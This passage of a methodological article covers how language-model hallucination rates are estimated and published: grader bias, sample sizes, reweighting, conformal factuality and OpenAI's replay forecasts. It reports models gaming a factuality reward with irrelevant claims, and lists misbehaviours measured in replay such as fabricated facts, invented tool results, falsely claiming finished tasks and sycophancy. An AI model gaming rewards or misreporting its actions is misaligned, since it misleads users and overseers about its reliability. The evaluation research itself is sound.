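The method assumes that the detector has the same precision and recall on the test passages as on the answers whose error rate is unknown. Recall may well carry over if the errors are of the same kind. Precision generally will not, because it depends on how common errors are. For the earlier grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, about 96% of flags are right on test passages where half the text is wrong, but only 42% are right on answers with a true error rate of 2.6%. A researcher who observed a rate of 5% on those answers and used the precision from the test passages would get 0.05 × 0.96 /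 0.80, or 6%, more than double the true rate.

The multilingual study used GPT-4 to insert errors into its test passages, so those passages probably contained more errors than ordinary answers do. If so, the published rates are too high. Their correlation with estimates based on human labels does not rule this out, because it would be just as strong if every estimate were double the true rate.

The correction also contributes to the differences between languages. Hebrew had the highest estimated rate, but the detector had marked only about 6.7% of the Hebrew text. The formula multiplied that share by about 2.5 because the detector's recall on the Hebrew test passages was 33%, compared with 76% on average. The Hebrew text may really contain many errors that the detector missed, but an underestimate of recall would produce the same result.

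Using human labels instead of GPT-4's lowers every German estimate by about a quarter. The human labels were not fully independent of GPT-4's, because the researchers hired only annotators who reached 40% agreement with GPT-4 in a trial. When several people had labelled a passage, the researchers used the labels of whoever agreed with GPT-4 most.

### Grading with the training reward

If the same grader supplies the training reward and the final score, the score can improve faster than the model does. Suppose a model makes 150 unsupported claims, of which the grader can detect 120. Training removes 100 of the detectable claims and none of the other 30. The grader now finds 20 unsupported claims instead of 120, a reduction of 83%, but 50 remain, so the true reduction is 67%. Although the grader hasn't changed, its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 40% because it can't detect 30 of the remaining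 50.

Human checks of trained models are rare, but those that exist suggest this risk is real. In biographies written by Tian and colleagues' trained model, the automatic checker that had supplied the training signal found errors in 8% of claims, while people found errors in 15%. In HARPO, where the same judge provided the reward and the final grades, the judge caught only 61% of flawed summaries in a separate test. Assuming the judge raised no false alarms, the published rate of 1.08% would correspond to a true rate of 1.8% if it caught the same share of the trained model's errors, or 5.4% if training had reduced that share to 20%.

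In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by running VeriScore with different language models in training and in testing. This guards against the trained model exploiting the quirks of one language model, but not against weaknesses in VeriScore's design.

One such weakness is giving credit for irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues reran this method and found that about 36% of the trained model's biographies contained true claims that did not address the prompt. The reward rose with the number of these claims. On general factual requests, the trained model's precision was 62.4%, compared with 61.8% for the original model. With irrelevant claims removed, the trained model did slightly worse than the original, at 47.1% compared with 49.1%. But on biographies, removing them turned the trained model's small deficit into a small lead, so irrelevant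 claims do not explain all of the results.

The rerun was part of a comparison of five training methods. Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with each method and tested each version in the same way. None substantially improved on the untrained model. On biographies, the untrained model's precision was 35.1%, and FLAME, FactAlign and the method from Chen and colleagues all scored between 33% and 35%. FAITH scored highest, at 37.4%, but its answers averaged 0.4 supported claims each.

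They also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward gave higher scores to the untrained model than to the model trained with FLAME. Rewards that disagree this much cannot all be good measures of factual accuracy.

These results cast doubt on how well the published gains carry over to a new setting, but they don't show that the original gains were false. Amatya and colleagues used less training than the original studies, running only a tenth of the original steps for Chen and colleagues' method. They also trained each method only once, so luck could have affected the results. When they tested FactAlign's released model, it did improve on its starting point.

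### Small samples and related claims

Even with a perfect grader, the measured rate would be uncertain, because researchers test only a sample of answers. Suppose a model makes no errors in 300 answers. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 300 answers without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%. After *n* independent answers without an error, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 answers without an error.

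Nine of HARPO's 831 summaries were flawed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2%. That range accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes.

Comparing two models takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 1%, a researcher would need about 2,300 independent answers from each model. Asking both models the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because question difficulty then affects both alike.

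Counting claims instead of answers enlarges the sample less than it appears to, because claims in the same answer are not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get a whole biography wrong. Ten biographies may contain 300 claims, and if all of them are right, the upper limit on the error rate is 1% when the claims are treated as independent. In the extreme case, where the claims in each biography are either all right or all wrong, the 10 biographies provide only 10 observations, and the upper limit is 26%.

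Real data usually fall somewhere in between. A standard formula for the effective number of independent claims is

total claims / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same answer. With 300 claims, 30 per answer and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is 77, and the upper limit is about 4%. Checking three claims in each of 100 answers would therefore give a much more precise result than checking 30 claims in each of 10.

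A method called the cluster bootstrap allows for these correlations without a formula. It draws whole answers at random from the sample, returning each one before the next draw, until it has a new sample of the original size. It then recalculates the error rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this with 82 scientific papers, keeping all the comments on each paper together. In every repetition, it also varied the grader's sensitivity and specificity to reflect the small number of human labels. (The bootstrap fails if the sample contains no errors, because every repetition then gives a rate of zero.)

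These intervals account for the choice of test questions and, in the best cases, the grader's mistakes, but not for variation between training runs. Training a model again from the same starting point may produce a different error rate, and the only way to measure that difference is to train more than once.

### Combining human and machine labels

Human labels are accurate but expensive, and machine labels are cheap but biased. Prediction-powered inference combines a few of the first with many of the second. People label a random sample of the claims, the machine grades all of them, and the human labels show how far off the machine is. A later version, called PPI++, uses this formula, which Fiedler gives for the share of correct answers but which works equally well for errors:

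estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (machine rate on all claims − machine rate on the sample)

λ sets how much weight the machine's labels get.

Suppose a grader flags 5% of 10,000 claims as unsupported. People label a random 500 of the 10,000 and find that 17, or 3.4%, are unsupported. The grader flagged 6% of those 500, compared with 5% overall, so the sample probably contains a higher share of unsupported claims than the full set. If λ, the weight given to this difference, is 0.4, the estimate is 3.4 + 0.4 × (5 − 6), or 3.0%.

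In the original version of the method, λ is always 1. PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. For the grader in the earlier example, with a true rate of 2.6%, the best value is about 0.4, and the 500 human labels then give an estimate about as precise as 700 would alone. Setting λ to 1 would make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone, because the grader's false alarms would add too much noise. If the grader is useless, the best λ is close to zero, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

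The method can be used without knowing the grader's sensitivity or specificity. If people label a fresh sample from the trained model, their labels will show whether training has made errors harder for the grader to detect. This takes more labeling than reusing one set of labels, but it avoids the mistake that reversed the ranking of Gemma and Qwen. In that comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead as about 15 points rather than 4.8.

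At low error rates, the savings are modest, and a random sample contains few errors. With a true rate of 1%, 500 claims would include about five errors. Mistakes by the human labellers also go straight into the estimate. Amatya and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 22% of the claims, so a study with one labeller may need a second person to check the difficult claims.

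## Estimating the rate in real use

With an accurate grader and a large enough sample, a developer can measure how often a model is wrong on a set of test questions. Users ask different questions, in different proportions and often with different settings, so the error rate they experience can differ from the measured one. The difference can come from the mix of questions, from the model getting the same questions wrong more or less often, or from both. A developer who knows what people ask can correct for the mix by reweighting the test results, but needs a new test to measure a change in the error rate on the same questions.

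### Correcting for a different mix of questions

The correction, called reweighting, needs an error rate for each type of question and the share of real questions that belong to each type:

rate in use = sum over all types of (share of the type in use × error rate on that type)

Suppose a test has 80% common questions, 15% specialist ones and 5% about rare subjects, while real users ask 50%, 30% and 20%.

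| Type of question | Error rate | Share of test | Share of use | Adds to test rate | Adds to rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% | 80% | 50% | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Specialist | 8% | 15% | 30% | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Rare | 30% | 5% | 20% | 1.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 8.9% |

Users see errors from the same model two and a half times as often as the test suggests. Estimating an error rate per claim requires weighting each type of question by its share of claims, rather than its share of questions, because some types get longer answers than others.

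The developer can also weight each test answer by its question type's share of real use divided by that type's share of the test. Here the weights are 0.625 for common questions, 2 for specialist ones and 4 for rare ones. The weighted average of the errors is again 8.9%.

The same arithmetic can separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new questions. If users start with the test's mix of questions, the rate in use is 3.5%. A better model, with error rates of 0.5%, 6% and 25%, would lower it to 2.55% on the same mix. But if people then trust the model with harder questions and the mix shifts to 50/30/20, the rate would rise to about 7.1%, even though the model is better on every type of question. The better model would lower the rate by about 1 point, while the harder questions would raise it by 4.5 points.

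### When reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot correct for a type of question that is missing from the test. If 5% of real questions are about uploaded spreadsheets and the test has none, the error rate on those questions could be anything from 0% to 100%. With a rate of 8.9% on everything else, the overall rate could be anywhere from 8.5% to 13.5%.

Types with few test questions cause a milder version of the same problem. In a test of 1,000 questions with the original mix, only 50 are about rare subjects, yet those 50 account for two thirds of the estimated rate in use. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.1 percentage points for the test rate and 2.9 points for the reweighted rate. A developer who expects to reweight should therefore include extra questions of the difficult types. With equal numbers of each type, 1,000 questions would give a margin of about 1.4 points.

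The question types may also be too broad. If the specialist questions in the test are mostly about medicine and those in real use are mostly about tax law, the 8% may not apply. The correction also goes out of date when users change what they ask, as in the example of the better model. A developer can't know the new mix of questions before release, because the release itself helps change it.

### Removing claims until a limit holds

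Instead of estimating the error rate, a developer can choose a limit and delete doubtful claims until the answers meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set a safety margin for new cases. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers a set of calibration questions, and a second prompt splits each answer into claims.
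2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The most successful score counts how many of five freshly sampled answers contain the same claim.
3. People label each claim as right or wrong.
4. For each answer, a program finds the lowest cutoff that is safe, meaning that every claim scoring at or above it is right, and that this stays true at any higher cutoff.
5. The program sorts these cutoffs and picks one that is high enough for the chosen share of answers.
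6. When a user asks a new question, the system deletes every claim that scores below the cutoff and merges the rest into a text.

If α is the largest acceptable share of answers with an error and *n* is the number of calibration questions, the program picks the cutoff in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 50 questions and a limit of 20%, the position is 51 × 0.8 = 40.8, so the program picks the 41st lowest cutoff.

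The new question also has a lowest safe cutoff, which is unknown. If the question comes from the same source as the other 50, its cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among theirs. The chosen cutoff therefore has a 41/51 chance, or about 80.4%, of being high enough. In general, the chance that every remaining claim is right is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

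This limit applies to answers, not claims, so with α at 20%, one answer in five may still contain an error. It is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions. Mohri and Hashimoto split each of their 50-question sets in half 1,000 times, using one half to choose the cutoff and the other to test it. The share of fully correct answers was close to the target on average, but its standard deviation was about 9 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from testing on only 25 answers.

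The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, because an empty answer counts as correct, but the system would then have to delete nearly everything. The method's practical value depends on how many true claims survive, and so on how well the scores separate right claims from wrong ones. On biographies, the method raised the share of fully correct answers from under a third to about 80% while deleting about half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 points, to 93%, while deleting about a quarter of the claims.

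Some of the shortened answers are still useful. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept an outline of his career. GPT-4's original answer about John Estes listed four people of that name, but the shortened version kept only the blues singer. A reader looking for the American football player would find nothing about him and no sign that the original had mentioned him.

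#### Why the questions have to match

The proof requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This fails when users ask a different mix of questions from the calibration set. Suppose a cutoff leaves an error in 5% of answers to common questions, 20% of answers to specialist ones and 50% of answers to rare ones. If the calibration set is 80% common, 15% specialist and 5% rare questions, 9.5% of answers contain an error, which meets a limit of 10%. If users' questions are 50% common, 30% specialist and 20% rare, 18.5% of answers contain one.

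Even when the mix of questions is right, the limit is an average over all of them. People who ask mainly about rare subjects would find an error in half of the answers they get while the system as a whole stayed within its limit.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) extends the guarantee to a chosen set of reweightings. For example, if the set includes a separate weight for each subject, the limit holds for every subject and so for any mix of them. The extension covers covariate shift, in which the questions change but the relation between a question and its answer does not. It doesn't help with subjects left out of the set. Later work on the same problem includes *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Certify or Refuse* (2026), which deals with systems that may decline some questions.

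A guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the model's settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets while varying temperature and quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory. Changing these settings after calibration altered the confidence scores, so the old cutoff no longer matched them. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under other settings. Reweighting corrects for changes in the questions, so it can't fix this change in the answers. The remedy is to recalibrate with the settings that users will get.

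All of these methods need labelled answers. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, tried to estimate the rate without them for tasks defined by examples in the prompt, such as a few news items already sorted by topic. The model generates more examples of the task, and the method checks whether the model's original response is still probable given those examples. The estimates were accurate on the tasks tested, but the method assumes that the model's predictions behave like those of a consistent statistical model. Most questions to a chatbot also come without examples, and a model that is consistently wrong would probably generate examples that agree with its mistake.

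### OpenAI's tests on production prompts

A developer can avoid much of this by testing on the questions that users ask. OpenAI did so for the GPT-5 card, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. A grading model with web access looked for major and minor errors and marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as wrong, compared with 12.7% of o3's.

Shorter responses explain only about a fifth of the drop in wrong claims per response. According to OpenAI's chart, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7. With the error rates, that works out to about 0.3 wrong claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1 for o3. At o3's error rate, gpt-5-thinking's slightly shorter responses would still have contained almost one wrong claim each.

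The prompts make these rates more relevant to ordinary use than most published ones. However, people who checked the grader's work agreed with it on only 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to be better than the people at finding real errors. That is reassuring about missed errors, but a single agreement figure is not enough to correct the rates for the grader's mistakes. The rates are also for ChatGPT with browsing, while many programs that use the models through OpenAI's API do not let them browse.

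OpenAI did not report whether the new model's improvement in accuracy held up in real use. It did compare test results with real use for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a drop of 64%. In early trials on live traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. In this case the test predicted the change in real use quite well. A similar comparison for factual errors would be more useful than another benchmark.

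#### The series after GPT-5

OpenAI described the same kind of test in its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, and the table lists the results beside the earlier ones. The GPT-5.2 figures come from a summary of the card by Aigazine, an online publication.

| Model | Published in | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-5 card | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
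| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking's results differ greatly between the two cards. Its share of wrong claims fell by three quarters, while its share of responses with a major error rose by half. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the way it splits responses into claims, and it notes that comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models. Whatever the reason, the results from the two cards can't be treated as a continuous series.

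Comparing models only within the same card gives a better estimate of how much the rate of wrong claims fell, because the two cards used different prompts. GPT-5 Thinking had 35% of o3's rate in the first card, and GPT-5.2 Thinking had 73% of GPT-5 Thinking's rate in the second. Multiplying the two gives 26%, a drop of about 74%, whereas comparing o3's 12.7% directly with GPT-5.2's 0.8% gives a drop of 94%. The 74% estimate assumes that the ratios would have been the same on either set of prompts, which is plausible but unproven.

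Descriptions of the results also differ. Aigazine reported that hallucinations had dropped by 30 to 40 percent, while OpenAI described the same model as on a par with its predecessors or slightly better. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that quotes Mashable's report on OpenAI's documentation, gives a third set of figures. Its hallucination rates are 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, apparently without browsing, and it does not give the denominator. Someone searching for GPT-5 Thinking's "hallucination rate" could therefore find any of five numbers between 1.1% and 16.8%.

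The GPT-5.2 card added a breakdown by subject, using a classifier to pick out prompts in five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five. In the HalluHard benchmark, the same model with web search failed on 35.6% of its claims about legal cases. Both results may well be right, because HalluHard's questions are deliberately obscure, while people often ask ChatGPT legal questions about much more familiar things. A lawyer who uses the model for case research should expect a rate closer to HalluHard's.

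### Conversations that users flagged

Later announcements relied more on deliberately difficult prompts. In *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, Peters reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. OpenAI also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations users had flagged for factual errors. These are relative changes, so they don't show how many errors remain.

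OpenAI also used flagged conversations in its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 and its September card for GPT-6 Astra. It found that Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on these conversations was largest at the settings with the least reasoning. OpenAI warned that the rates are not production rates.

Developers can measure improvement more easily on difficult prompts. If fewer than 1% of claims are wrong on ordinary prompts, most of the grader's flags may be false alarms, and detecting an improvement takes a very large sample. OpenAI switched to difficult prompts in its tests of harmful content because its models already did almost perfectly on the older ones. It has not explained why it made the same change in its factual tests.

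But flagged conversations are a biased sample in ways that reweighting can't fix. Users flag only the errors they notice, so a wrong date in an obscure biography is less likely to be flagged than a wrong football score. The sample is also biased against the model that made the flagged errors. Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts and each gets 5 wrong, including 2 that both get wrong. If users flag all of the first model's errors, the test set consists of those 5 prompts. The second model fails on only 2 of them, so it appears to make 60% fewer errors, although the two models are equally accurate on the full 100.

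### Astra's changing figure

The hallucination rate in OpenAI's 3 September 2026 announcement of Astra changed twice in just over a day. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) traced the changes through archived copies of the page.

| Version of the page | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
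| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

Most people first saw the page with the lower figures. OpenAI had published it shortly after 2 p.m. and then withdrawn it. The company said it could not disclose the reason, but that it had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson also said the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. According to a note on the page, each score was the highest at any level of reasoning effort.

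Noise of a few points matters a lot when the rate itself is 4.2%. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the first version of the page and about a fifth in the second. The two rates fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, which would fit a change in the grader or the test set better than a change in one of the models, but the published information isn't enough to determine the cause.

Readers also can't tell whether the swing was due to chance, because OpenAI did not publish the number of independent answers in each run. With 500 per run, a difference between 4.2% and 2% would be at the edge of what chance could produce, while with 5,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, complained that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even how many test items it had.

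Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less surprised. He pointed out that the model version, its settings and the grading often change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed in the test when they revise a published result.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can get closer to real use before release by giving the new model real conversations to continue. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. The procedure is:

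1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use a grading model to count each kind of misbehaviour in the replies. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

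Because the sample is random, common and rare requests appear in the same proportions as in recent use, so no reweighting is necessary. The new model is also less likely to detect that it is being tested. A classifier judged 5.1% of replayed conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, and it made similar forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of harmful content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of difficult prompts. The predicted sizes of the changes were less accurate. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay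 the same as for the previous model, although they were better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most.

#### Whether it works for factual errors

None of the 20 categories covers ordinary factual errors. The closest is "fabricated facts", in which a model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it is not. The table shows the number of cases per 100,000 replies for this category and three others related to honesty.

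| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

The forecast for invented tool results accurately predicted that the rate would triple. The forecast for fabricated facts predicted that the rate would halve, but it rose by a fifth. For every category in the table except tool results, the previous model's rate would have been a better forecast.

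Fabrications of this kind are also only a small part of the problem. They occurred in about 0.27% of GPT-5.2's replies, while 5.8% of responses had major factual errors, according to the GPT-5.2 card. The samples and graders differ, but this rough comparison suggests that the model's reasoning usually contains no sign that an erroneous claim is false. A grader for ordinary factual errors would have to check claims against outside sources, as the grader for the production prompts did.

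That would cost more per reply, but factual errors are common enough that a developer would need far fewer replies. If 5% of responses contain a major error, 10,000 replayed conversations would give a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, before allowing for the grader's mistakes. The grader would also have to account for dates, because the right answer to a question about the latest election may have changed since the user asked it. OpenAI has both parts of such a test, but the published results do not combine them. The GPT-5.6 card uses replay to test for harmful content, and the Astra card uses it to test for model misbehaviour in coding tasks set by OpenAI staff. OpenAI cautions that the staff results do not directly measure safety among outside users, whose requests differ.

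#### Limits of replay

Most of the largest forecasting errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfect copy of the product, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. In forecasts of factual accuracy, the search tool is probably the hardest part to copy, because the web changes between the original conversation and the replay.

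The replay sample also excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Replay tests only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how users would react to the new model or what they would start asking it. Even with a single model in service, rates varied from week to week, and for the typical category this variation was larger than the difference between successive models. Some of the variation may have come from changes to the system prompt, but whatever the cause, it means that a forecast based on December's conversations may not hold in March.

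Outsiders cannot access ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. The team tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts, the team picked the better of two models 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to rank models with similar rates.

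### What a published rate should state

A reader can use an error rate only with some knowledge of how the developer obtained it. At a minimum, a published rate should come with:

- what counts as an error, and whether minor errors and unsupported but possibly true claims are included
- the denominator, such as claims, responses or questions
- how often the model abstained and, for long answers, how many claims it made
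- where the questions came from, when people asked them and how the developer selected them
- the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting, its system prompt and the tools it could use
- how often the grader misses errors and how often it raises false alarms, measured on answers from the same model
- the number of questions and a margin of error
- error rates for separate types of question, with the share of each type in the test
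- any change in the test since the last published result, with the old model's score on the new test

The GPT-5 card meets several of these requirements. It defines both of its rates, describes the source of the prompts, states that browsing was on and gives the number of correct claims per response. But its section on hallucinations gives no sample size or margin of error, and only one overall figure for the grader's accuracy. The Astra card clearly explains where its conversations came from and what its rates do not measure, but it provides far less data for calculations.

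Some of these details are commercially sensitive, and a company may not want to reveal the mix of questions its customers ask. It could still publish the error rate for each type of question, and organisations that use the model could apply those rates to their own mix. With the rates from the first example (1% for common questions, 8% for specialist ones and 30% for rare ones), a law firm whose staff ask 20% common, 60% specialist and 20% rare questions would expect an error rate of 11%. Its lawyers could then test this estimate by checking a few hundred randomly chosen answers, which would also show whether the developer's question types fit the firm's work.
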